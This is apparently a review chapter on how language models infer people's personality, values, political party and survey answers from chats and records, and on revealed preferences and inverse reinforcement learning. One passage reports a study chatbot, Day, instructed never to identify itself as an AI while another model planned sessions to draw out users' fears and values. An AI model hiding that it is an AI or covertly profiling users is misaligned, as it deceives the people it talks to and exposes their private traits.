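A press article, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), gives a higher figure, an accuracy of up to 61%. Accuracy was best for agreeableness and emotional stability and poor for conscientiousness. Extraversion is not among the best results, probably because plain accuracy and gain over the baseline rank the traits differently, since plain accuracy is high wherever most users fall into one group. The article also reports that accuracy rose with the length of the chat history, which is more worrying for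 heavy users than either percentage.

Commercial assistants already build such profiles as a by-product of remembering their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) found psychological insights about the user in 52% of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT accounts.

### Guessing a person's party from posts about other things

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether language models can tell Democrats from Republicans by what people write about religion, sport or music. They used about 2,000 Reddit users and 3,511 Debate.org members who had named their party. GPT-4o read either a single Debate.org argument or all of a user's collected comments in one Reddit community, then guessed the writer's party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

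Lee and colleagues report F1 scores. The F1 for Republicans combines the share of people labelled Republican who really are (precision) with the share of Republicans whom the model finds (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then average the F1 for the two parties. When the two groups are the same size, this average is usually close to the share of correct labels, and random guessing scores 0.5.

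On single texts about non-political topics, GPT-4o scored only about 0.61 on either site. Across all texts, including political ones, the guesses in which it reported the least confidence were no better than chance, while those in which it reported the most scored above 0.8. This suggested combining each person's texts by taking a vote among only the most confident guesses.

Suppose a model guesses a person's political party from each of nine texts they wrote. For six texts it is right half the time, and for the other three it is confident and right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, a majority vote among all nine guesses gives the correct party 74% of the time, because the six random guesses often outvote the better ones. A vote among only the three confident guesses is right 90% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real errors are not independent. For example,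 a Democrat who goes to church and hunts will mislead the model in the same way in several texts.

Voting among the most confident guesses raised the score for non-political texts to 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. Political texts scored 0.750 and 0.829, so users gained little privacy by avoiding politics. Discussions of other topics can include political remarks, so Lee and colleagues used a separate classifier to remove texts that seemed political, and the results still held. Religion was the most revealing non-political topic on Debate.org, with a score of 0.742, followed by science and health. Sport, music, fashion and films revealed less.

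The Reddit score is probably much higher than a model would achieve on the general public. Reddit users do not state their party, so Lee and colleagues took 1,000 people from each of two partisan communities, r/Conservative and r/democrats, choosing those whose comments other members had upvoted. The sample consists of committed partisans. It leaves out people who vote for a party out of habit but use Reddit to discuss other things, and people who switch between parties. The Debate.org score is a better guide, though people who enjoy debating strangers are not typical voters either.

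### Values from a month of texting

Unlike these studies, one by Yun and colleagues measured values. In it, 20 people texted a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had instructions to act as a good friend and never identify itself as an AI. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages and talked to it for about 3.3 hours in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in the PVQ on each person's behalf.

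Yun and colleagues present the chats as casual, because Day's basic instructions did not mention values. But at the start of each session, Gemini analysed the earlier chats and wrote Day a strategy for the next one. One of the two templates for these strategies included an instruction to look for the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The conversations were therefore probably more revealing than ordinary chats with an assistant, and Peters's experiment shows how much probing can matter.

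The model gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it seems, because always guessing 4 would come within one point of half the possible answers.

Yun and colleagues also report a statistic that corrects for this, the quadratic weighted kappa, for each value:

κ = 1 − D / D(shuffled)

D is the average squared difference between the model's ratings and the participants' own. D(shuffled) is the same average with the model's ratings matched to participants at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the model does no better than it would with its ratings shuffled. In the earlier example of ten people, guessing 5 for everyone gives a kappa of 0.

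The table shows some of the values, from the highest kappa to the lowest.

| Value | Same answer | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Stimulation | 35% | 62% | 0.37 |
| Dependability | 38% | 79% | 0.24 |
| Power over resources | 22% | 49% | 0.11 |
| Face | 19% | 51% | 0.07 |
| Independent thought | 38% | 75% | 0.01 |

Three-quarters of the model's estimates for independent thought were within one point, but they gave almost no indication of who valued it more. Its estimates for humility were further off on average but did distinguish between people who valued it more and less, so the percentages alone wrongly suggest that the model was better at telling people apart on independent thought.

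The ranking of the values is not very reliable, since with 20 people chance can easily move a kappa by 0.2. The published percentages fit 63 comparisons per value, not the 60 that 20 people answering three items each would give, so the figures may include a twenty-first person.

### How much of the agreement is personal?

Yun and colleagues summarise the overall agreement as a rank correlation of about 0.58 across the 19 values. A rank correlation is r calculated from the order of the scores instead of the scores themselves. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.47 that acquaintances achieved for the four broad groups of values in Dobewall and colleagues' study. That study compared people on one value at a time, whereas the 0.58 also reflects the similar order in which most people rank the values.

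It is possible to work out how much the shared order could contribute. Each score is the average for that value plus the person's departure from the average. If the model gave everybody the average profile, its correlation with the real scores would be

r = √(share of the variation that comes from differences between the averages)

If that share were one third, the average profile would correlate with people's scores at √(1/3), or 0.58, without any information about the individuals. A third is plausible, given how far apart the averages were in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. Yun and colleagues do not report how well the average profile would have done, so their 0.58 does not establish that the model inferred anything about individuals.

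The kappas are better evidence, because each compares people on a single value. They average 0.25 across the 19 values, but they are based on single questions. Averaging three questions per value would cancel some of the random error. Given how consistently the participants and the model each answered the questions for a value, the equivalent figure for the averages is roughly 0.38. Kappa is also lower when a model's ratings are all too high or too low by the same amount. In the example of ten people, the second model had everyone in the right order but one point too low, and its kappa was only 0.44. Gemini made errors of this kind, rating self-direction too high and tradition too low, so it may have ordered people somewhat better than the kappas suggest.

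A correlation of about 0.4 would be clearly higher than the 0.22 from browsing and phone records, and slightly lower than an acquaintance achieves. The estimate is rough because it comes from 20 participants, mostly in their early twenties and recruited through the researchers' own networks. Some of the correlation may also reflect cultural background. The participants reported 15 cultural identities, and a model that reads messages in Korean or a mention of a Catholic family can guess how much a person values tradition without learning much else about them.

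### Silence, a kebab and shame

Yun and colleagues let participants read the model's reasons for every answer, and these show where it went wrong. One PhD student had rated the security and stability of his country at 5, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Few people bring up national defence when they text a friend about their day, so not mentioning it is weak evidence of how much they care. The instructions required the model to score every item from 1 to 6, with no option to leave one blank.

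The model sometimes rated a value correctly even though the participant had never discussed it. Another participant had never mentioned national security either, but he played strategy games about the Second World War, read about the risks of AI and was heading for law school. From these details the model gave him a 5, which matched his own answer. But it did not connect a third participant's talk about meditation with his love of nature, a link that seemed obvious to him, and it rated him 2 where he had rated himself 6.

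At other times the model read too much into the evidence it had. One man had rated being wealthy at 5, and the model gave him a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. "Why is this related to wealth?" he asked. The model had trouble with the wealth items in general. Participants who wanted the power that money brings usually also wanted to be rich and to own expensive things. The model treated these as separate questions, and its three ratings had an alpha of −0.12, so they did not measure any single thing.

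Some errors came from confusing an emotion with a goal. A business analyst had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model inferred with 95% confidence that avoiding shame was very important to her and rated it 6. She had rated it 3, because she doesn't much care what other people think of her. Being often ashamed is closer to a trait, while the questionnaire measures face, the goal of protecting one's public image. The model made the same mistake with a man who liked to provoke the chatbot to see how it would react. It inferred that he wanted power over others and rated him 5, but he had answered 2.

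Lee and colleagues' method of relying on confident guesses might reduce errors about subjects a person never mentioned, if the model were less confident about those subjects. It would not have helped in the business analyst's case, because the model was wrong despite being confident.

### Readers disagree about which values a post expresses

The model accounts for only part of this error, because people also disagree about which values a piece of writing reflects. Suppose Ines texts that she stayed in again on Saturday and saved forty euros. One friend might infer that she values security, while another might think she is being humble about her salary or had a dull weekend.

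Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, measured how much readers disagree. After training and a short test, 1,079 Americans each read 30 posts from X, formerly Twitter, and rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20. This measure is strict, as Epstein and colleagues point out, because most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0 and one small difference can reorder the rest. The comparisons between raters are more useful than the figure itself.

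| Compared with one reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts that readers mostly agreed on | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

For the last row, Epstein and colleagues asked each reader 25 extra questions about posts that people tend to see differently. Adjusting for their answers helped, which shows that some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between readers and not just carelessness. Part of the disagreement comes from the readers' own values. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly a reader held the value predicted how much of it they saw in posts.

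The ratings describe what a post expresses, not what its author cares about. Adjusting a model to a particular reader makes it better at predicting what that reader will see in a post, but could make it worse at judging the author if the reader tends to project. When the goal is to infer the author's values, random differences in how a reader interprets individual messages cancel out over 159 messages, but a consistent slant remains, and more messages only make the wrong answer look better supported. Gemini's tendency to rate self-direction too high and tradition too low is such a slant. Correcting it means comparing the model's ratings with questionnaire answers from people like the user. This requires some of the questionnaires that prompting was supposed to make unnecessary, though it should take far fewer than training a model from scratch.

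### When the model and the person disagree

In the blind comparison of charts, 15 of Yun and colleagues' 20 participants chose the chart of their own survey answers over the model's version. If the charts were equally convincing, at least 15 would do so by chance only about one time in fifty. The survey should therefore be the default when the two conflict, but individual disagreements had several causes, and not all of them were errors by the model.

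Some participants had misunderstood the questionnaire. One asked what "power over resources" meant and, after hearing the explanation, said she would have answered as the model did. Another misread several questions and noticed only when he saw the model's reasons. In these cases the model's answer was probably closer to the truth, so a study that counts every mismatch as the model's error understates the model's accuracy.

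Others accepted the facts behind the model's ratings but interpreted them differently. A historian had rated caring for nature at 5, and the model gave her a 2. She thought the 2 was partly fair, because she cares a lot about nature but does little to protect it. The questionnaire measures what is important to her, so her 5 is still correct by that standard. Better text analysis will not settle whether a value that rarely leads to action should count for less.

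The hardest cases are those where people may be deceiving themselves. The PhD student said that he counselled himself about his choice of career, while a wish to be rich showed in his chats. He thought the model sometimes captured what he really believed better than his own answers did. He may be right, or he may have complained to Day about his stipend on a few bad evenings and the model mistook a mood for a value. We can't tell which from his opinion of the model, because he formed it after reading the model's case.

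The same student gave the clearest example of why this matters. The model had scored national security low because he never talked about it, and he accepted the score even though silence doesn't prove a lack of concern. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues saw this in several participants and call it automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. The explanations were fluent, personal and written in the first person, as if by the participant. Yun and colleagues suggest adding friction, for example by giving reasons for and against each inference and showing how uncertain the model is.

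Researchers often check an inference by showing it to the person and asking whether it is right. If the model's explanation can change the person's mind, people will agree more often even when the inference is wrong. Yun and colleagues avoided this problem in their main figures, since participants filled in the survey before they saw any of the model's answers. But the problem does affect the finding that 13 of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. To find out how much of that conviction is justified, researchers could give participants equally fluent reasons for randomly chosen scores and see how many they accept.

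Another part of the study suggests that they would accept some. Different versions of a model answered questions about wealth, community and the participants' own lives on their behalf, and participants rated the answers without knowing which version had written them. On the personal questions, the version that had read their chats scored an average of 4.83 out of 6 for sounding like them, and a version that had seen only their 19 survey scores averaged 4.62. The version told to take the opposite views scored 2.27, so participants could recognise a bad match. But a version given random values still scored 3.70, and some participants said its answers were nice and general enough to suit anyone. The ratings also reflect both values and style. The version that had read the chats imitated each person's way of texting, and several participants said that an answer expressed their belief in words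 they would never use.

A better check would use evidence from outside both the questionnaire and the chats, such as ratings by close friends or a record of what the person did over the next year. Youyou and colleagues had such evidence for personality, but Yun and colleagues had none for values, so they could not tell who was right when a participant still disagreed with the model after both had given explanations.

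### Better models or better questions

The prompted models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should make fewer reasoning mistakes. A stronger model would probably not treat a cheap lunch as evidence about wealth, and might distinguish feeling ashamed from guarding one's image. It could also detect when the chats contain no evidence and report that, if its instructions allowed it to.

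A model cannot find opinions in chats that never touch on the subject. Peters's chatbots all ran on GPT-4, and the average correlation nearly quadrupled when their instructions changed from helping the user to drawing out the user's personality. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the same Facebook posts raised the correlation only slightly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the second comparison may understate how much a better model helps. Still, a developer who wants an assistant to know whether Ines cares about her country's security would probably do better to have the assistant ask her than to wait for a model that can guess.

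## Tests of whether a model can predict a person's next answer

Suppose an assistant has asked Ines several hundred questions and kept her answers. To act for her, for example by replying to a job offer while she is on holiday, it still has to predict a judgement she hasn't made yet. Researchers test this kind of prediction by giving a language model many of a person's answers and asking it to predict others it hasn't seen. Many call such a model a digital twin.

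Survey answers are much easier to interpret than behavioural traces, because everybody gets the same questions and the model doesn't have to work out which value, if any, a behaviour reflects. Poor predictions from survey answers therefore suggest that predictions from likes or chats are likely to be poor too, although a trace can sometimes contain a relevant fact that a questionnaire missed. Most of these tests measure various attitudes, opinions and choices, not Schwartz's values.

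### Two hundred answers against the majority answer

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test using the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 70 countries about topics such as religion, politics, trust and happiness. They turned the answers into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 of a person's statements, then tried to pick that person's answers to 39 other questions. Many of these questions concern beliefs or feelings rather than values.

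Jiang and colleagues tested ten models on predicting a person's survey answers. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographic facts and 63.5% with 200 statements. Always choosing the most common answer in the survey would have been right 65.0% of the time. All ten models scored between 55% and 65%, so none did better than that.

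How much the statements helped depended on the topic. GPT-4o predicted answers about happiness and well-being correctly 79% of the time with the statements and 80% without them, so its accuracy there did not depend on information about the individual. On religion, the statements raised its accuracy from 37% to 73%. On economic values, it stayed at 58%. A person's religious beliefs and practices tend to go together, so a few of them predict the rest well. Views on competition or income differences are evidently harder to predict from answers about other things.

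Two methods that drew on other people's answers did much better. One took a majority vote among the survey respondents who shared the most answers with the person, and was right 73.7% of the time. The other trained a small language model on other people's answers to the same questions and was right 74.7% of the time. So the 200 statements contained useful information about the individual, but the untrained models failed to extract most of it.

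### What a two-hour interview adds

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave the model more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, starting with their life stories and moving on to subjects such as race and policing. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social and political attitudes, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

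The study became known for a figure of 85%, which is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The simulated people therefore gave the right answer less than 85% of the time. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows its accuracy on 150 survey questions. The third column gives the same ratio, and the last column rescales accuracy so that always guessing the most common answer scores 0% and matching people's own consistency scores 100%.

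| Prediction | Accuracy | Ratio to own consistency | Progress from the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other people's answers, given the same information | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
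| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The ratio exaggerates how much the model has learned about the individual, because a prediction that ignores the individual already scores 75%. Even on the stricter scale in the last column, the model scores one half with the interview and two thirds with survey answers added. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn an individual's attitudes from what that person has said, without training on other people's answers.

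Park and colleagues also checked whether the simulations resembled the individuals or just a typical American. They compared each simulation's answers with those of a model that had no information about the person. Simulations built from demographics agreed with this generic model 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

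Part of the gain comes from looking up answers. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but participants had still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions during the interviews. They had also given the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentioned being enrolled as a student probably had no supervisor at work. This is good evidence for an assistant to use, since part of its job is to remember what Ines said. But its accuracy then depends on whether she has talked about something close to the question.

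The interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect their choices when money or reputation is at stake. An assistant that had heard Ines praise generosity might still misjudge how much she would give away.

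Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns a stake in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but revised the analysis afterwards.

### New questions for the same people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, later published in *Science Advances* (2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on questions less closely related to the information the twins had been given. They started from Twin-2K-500, the survey of 2,058 Americans with more than 500 questions that Ahn and colleagues used to estimate the retest ceiling. They invited the respondents back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Of these respondents, 1,784 took part, and each person's twin answered the same questions.

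| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is the error-based measure, on which a constant guess can score well. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts raised it by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The answers also improved the correlation slightly. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means the model places 56% of people on the correct side of the median, compared with 55% using demographics alone.

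*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result for twins built from the same dataset. Their accuracy was 76.5% with demographics alone and 75.7% with 500 of the person's own answers added. A few profile facts also predicted the twins' answers better than the real people's. A model told that Ines is a Social Democrat who works in a hospital may answer as a typical Social Democrat in a hospital would, even when her other answers suggest a different response.

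Park and colleagues report much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues do, including 0.86 for personality, but most of the difference comes from what they correlate. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues computed correlations across questions, while they computed theirs across people, one question at a time. Other studies that correlate across people also find low figures, such as the median of 0.028 that Ahn and colleagues cite from *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026).

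### Splitting an answer into its parts

A model can have an accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.2 because much of any answer doesn't depend on the individual. Ahn and colleagues make this precise by splitting each answer into four parts.

Suppose Ines rates her support for higher state pensions at 85 out of 100, while the average answer is 60. The average is the item mean, and her deviation from it is 25. A month later she answers the same question again and gives 77, so some of her deviation lasted and some of it didn't. The part that changes is noise. The part that lasts has two sources. She may give slightly higher answers than other people whatever the question, which is her person signal. The rest is her person-by-item signal, meaning that she supports pensions in particular. Her first answer might break down like this:

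answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

85 = 60 + 4 + 16 + 5

On the second occasion the first three parts are the same and the noise is −3, which gives 77.

Researchers can't separate the parts using one person's answers, but with thousands of repeated answers they can estimate how much each part contributes to the differences between people. Ahn and colleagues did this for 49 questions in Twin-2K-500. They then measured how much of each stable part the twins recovered and compared this with how much a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered. The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had not seen those earlier answers.

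| Part of the deviation | Share of the variation around item means | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

The first two rows add up to the 61% of variation that is stable. Nearly all of it is specific to the question, such as where Ines stands on pensions compared with everybody else. An assistant would most need to know this part, but the twins captured only a tenth of it. They captured a third of the much smaller part that comes from some people giving higher answers than others overall. Noise cannot explain the failure on question-specific variation, because an earlier answer to the same question, which also contains noise, recovered almost six times as much.

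The twins recovered a little real information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues matched the predictions from Peng's studies to the wrong people 10,000 times, the share of variation that the predictions explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%. The predictions also varied too little. For a typical question, they were spread only 63% as widely as the human answers. An assistant with this fault would treat users with unusual views as more average than they are.

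These problems have been easy to overlook. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used language models in place of human respondents, and only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported how well the average answer to each question would have predicted participants' responses.

### More information and newer models

Richer profiles improved the predictions in Peng's studies, but most of the variation between people remained unexplained. The predictions explained 0.1% of the variation in people's answers around each question's average with an empty profile, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Replacing GPT-4.1 with newer models did not improve the predictions. With the full record, GPT-5 explained 2.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%.

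The records contained more information than the language models used. Ahn and colleagues trained an ordinary regression on the same records and some participants' answers to each question, then tested it on other participants. It explained 9.0% of the variation in Peng's studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with the language models' 4.4% and 5.3%. The regression had an advantage, because the language models had no access to other people's answers. But it still left most of the stable variation unexplained, probably in part because the records contain nothing relevant to many of the questions.

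How well a model predicts a person's answers depends as much on the questions as on the method. Ten of the 49 questions asked people whether they supported particular policies, and on these the twins recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. They recovered less than 1% on the 29 questions that had nothing to do with policies, many of them from psychology experiments, although people's answers to those questions contained nearly as much stable individual signal. Ahn and colleagues could not determine whether the profiles lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. The profiles did include party and ideology, which are an obvious source of information for the policy questions.

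This partly reconciles Ahn's results with Park's. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which are closer to the ten policy questions than to the psychology experiments, and Park's participants had just spent two hours talking about such subjects. Values are probably also closer to these subjects than to the experiments, so a tenth may be too pessimistic for them. But nobody has split answers to Schwartz's questionnaire in this way, and a person's values could be harder to infer than their position on a policy that the parties fight over.

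Answers to political questions are not always easy to predict, though. In an American election survey that Ahn and colleagues also analysed, GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variation in ideology and 19% in party identification, but 5% in political interest and almost none in patriotism. Jiang's 200 statements improved GPT-4o's guesses about political systems only from 65.4% to 65.8%. Peng's twins also had ideological biases. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, they were more optimistic than the real participants about human behaviour and technology.

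### When training on other people helps

Training raised accuracy in Jiang's and Park's studies but lowered it in Ahn's. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on participants' earlier answers. The spread of the model's predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so the simulated population looked more realistic, but the model's recovery of the person-by-item signal fell by more than half. In a fine-tuned version of the Twin-2K-500 model, that recovery fell by about nine tenths.

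This is probably because Jiang and Park trained their models on other people's answers to the same questions the models were later tested on, while Peng's model was tested on new questions. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern across 210 social science experiments. A model trained on 170 of them explained 7.6% of the variation in answers around each item's average in those experiments, but only 0.7% in the other 40, where a model without this training explained 1.8%.

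An assistant will face both kinds of question. Its developer could ask thousands of people whether they would accept a temporary contract for better pay, find those whose other answers resemble Ines's, and predict her answer from theirs. But nobody else has decided whether to take this post at this hospital while her parents are getting old. The assistant would have to generalise from what it knows about her to predict decisions like that, and the models have done worst at this.

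### Twins built from a household panel

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the most encouraging correlation. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households for decades. They gave three openly available models up to 766 answers per person and tested them on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.59, which is three times Peng's figure and enough to put 70% of people on the correct side of the median. More answers helped, with one model's correlation rising from 0.30 when it had only basic demographics to 0.59 with all the answers.

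However, only seven of the test questions, or 3.8%, concerned attitudes, values and personality. More than a fifth were about migration and integration, and most of the rest were about housing, work, income, family and similar subjects. Many such facts can be predicted from one another. Someone who came to Germany as a refugee last year is unlikely to own a house there, and the panel deliberately includes many refugees and other migrants. Kinzinger and Hartmann also chose at random which questions to give the model and which to hold back, so many of the hidden questions were closely related to visible ones.

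Their result therefore shows that language models can use a long record to fill in the circumstances of someone's life. It doesn't contradict Ahn's finding that models struggle to predict how a person will judge something new. It also suggests that it may be better to keep a user's original answers than a summary, since two of the three models were 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate when they read the original questions and answers. For example, one woman chose the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all", when asked whether she gets annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary recorded that she does not react annoyed, but not how strongly she answered.

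Summaries don't always reduce accuracy this much. Park's model was right 68.7% of the time with bullet-point summaries of the interviews and 69.4% with the full transcripts. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) calls the evidence on compressing such records mixed. Summarising a conversation may lose less because the important information is mostly facts and opinions, rather than which of six options somebody chose.

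*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) built simulated people from a Dutch panel's answers before 2023 and tested them against the same people's later answers. This design is closer to an assistant's situation, because an assistant also has only a user's past to go on. According to Ahn and colleagues, the study's advice is to be most cautious when using such simulations to predict individuals.

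### Whose answers are harder to predict

Accuracy varies between groups of people. Scimex reports that Peng's twins were more accurate for people with high education and income. In Jiang's study, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did best for people in Oceania and worst for people in South America.

A gap in accuracy between groups can come partly from the people rather than the model. All of the Oceania respondents were from New Zealand, and their answers varied less than those from other continents, so predicting a typical answer was right more often. Groups also differed in how consistently they answered when Park's participants repeated the survey, by 3.5 percentage points between the most and least consistent education groups and by 5.2 points between political groups. A model that represented all groups equally well would still be less accurate for people who change their answers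 more.

The model accounts for the rest of the gap, and better information can reduce it. With demographics alone, Park's model had a gap of 6.9 points between education groups and 7.9 between political groups. With the interview and survey answers, these gaps shrank to 2.7 and 5.2, no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. The only gap that grew was between people who attend religious services more often and those who attend less often, from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Jiang's training on answers from around the world also helped the worst-served region, South America, most. Accuracy rose by 18 points there, compared with 13 in Oceania.

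Within any group, a profile with little information is worst for the people who disagree with the majority. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted their questions by how well a model without any personal information answered them. Adding each person's full record improved accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 on the easiest. If Ines agrees with most people, an assistant can serve her well without knowing her. The extra information matters when she disagrees with them, because the assistant's default guess is then most likely to be wrong.

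### From survey answers to traces

Traces could predict some answers better than surveys do, because they can cover subjects a survey leaves out. An email to a pension adviser contains information about pensions, while a personality questionnaire contains none, however long it is. Since most of the stable differences between people are specific to the question, one relevant message could improve a prediction more than a hundred answers about something else. Consistent with this, when Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text averaged about 1,300 words, and many people send that much to a chatbot within a few days.

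But those 1,300 words came from an interview designed to cover a person's whole life, while a week of chats may cover little more than spreadsheets and recipes. The summaries worked almost as well as the transcripts, so the model was relying mainly on what people had told the interviewer, not on how they talked. This is discouraging for attempts to infer attitudes from writing style, or from chats that are mostly about spreadsheets.

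Behavioural traces may have a clearer advantage in predicting behaviour, where interviews failed. Park and colleagues propose adding records of what people do, and cite earlier work suggesting that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can accurately predict their later behaviour. Such a model might correctly predict that Ines will spend Sunday evening answering work emails. But she may well wish she didn't, so an assistant that relied on this prediction to block out her Sunday evenings for email could be acting against her wishes.

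## Whether behaviour can reveal values at all

The problem of Ines's Sunday emails would remain even if a model could predict everything she does. Economists and computer scientists have tried to use people's behaviour to work out what they want, and both found that behaviour alone is not enough. Philosophers add that "what Ines wants" can mean several things, and an assistant has to serve one of them.

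### Preferences as patterns of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that made no claims about pleasure or satisfaction. If Ines buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money, she has revealed a preference for tea. The main requirement is consistency, so she should not buy coffee on another day when she could have had tea for the same money. Older theories used preferences to explain choices, but *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from the choices and treats the preference as a formal summary of them. On this definition, Ines's preferences are nothing more than the pattern in her choices, so a model that could predict her choice from any set of options would have captured them completely.

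The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing the reasons for them. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one. From the choices alone, the guest seems to contradict himself by preferring an apple to nothing in one case and nothing to an apple in the other. The choices are consistent if he is avoiding the rudeness of taking the last apple.

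Sen also objected that people often choose things they expect to make them worse off. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he calls this commitment and distinguishes it from sympathy, where helping someone else makes the helper feel better too. Suppose Ines works the Christmas shift, which she expects to hate, because a colleague with small children has done it three years running. An AI assistant that equated her choices with her preferences would infer that she likes working at Christmas and sign her up again next year.

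According to *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016), defenders of a newer version of the theory reply that it does not deny that people have motives. This is a fair answer if economists only want to predict what people will buy, but they usually want more. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that estimated Danes' preferences from how they owned and traded cars, then used the estimates to simulate tax rates that Denmark had never tried. The study concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off. A summary of people's choices can support that conclusion only if those choices are also good for them, which is a fairly safe assumption for cars but less so for how people spend Sunday evenings.

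### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Computer scientists came to the problem while trying to give machines goals. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a score that the programmer defines. The score is obvious in chess, but it is hard to write one for cleaning a table properly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents algorithms that instead start from the behaviour of someone who already acts optimally and search for a reward that would explain it. There are always many such rewards. For example, if every action earned zero, any behaviour would be optimal.

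The method can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust report that Google applied it to 110 million trips in Google Maps to learn how drivers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, measured by the expert's true reward, even if it never recovers that reward. But an assistant that only imitates Ines will also answer her emails on Sundays. To do better than she does, it has to separate what she is trying to achieve from how well she achieves it.

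Since people don't always choose the best option, researchers usually assume that they choose better options more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and U(a) is how good the option is for the person. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, choices are random when β is 0 and always optimal as β approaches infinity. With only two options, a and b, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

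ln(P(a)/P(b)) = β(U(a) − U(b))

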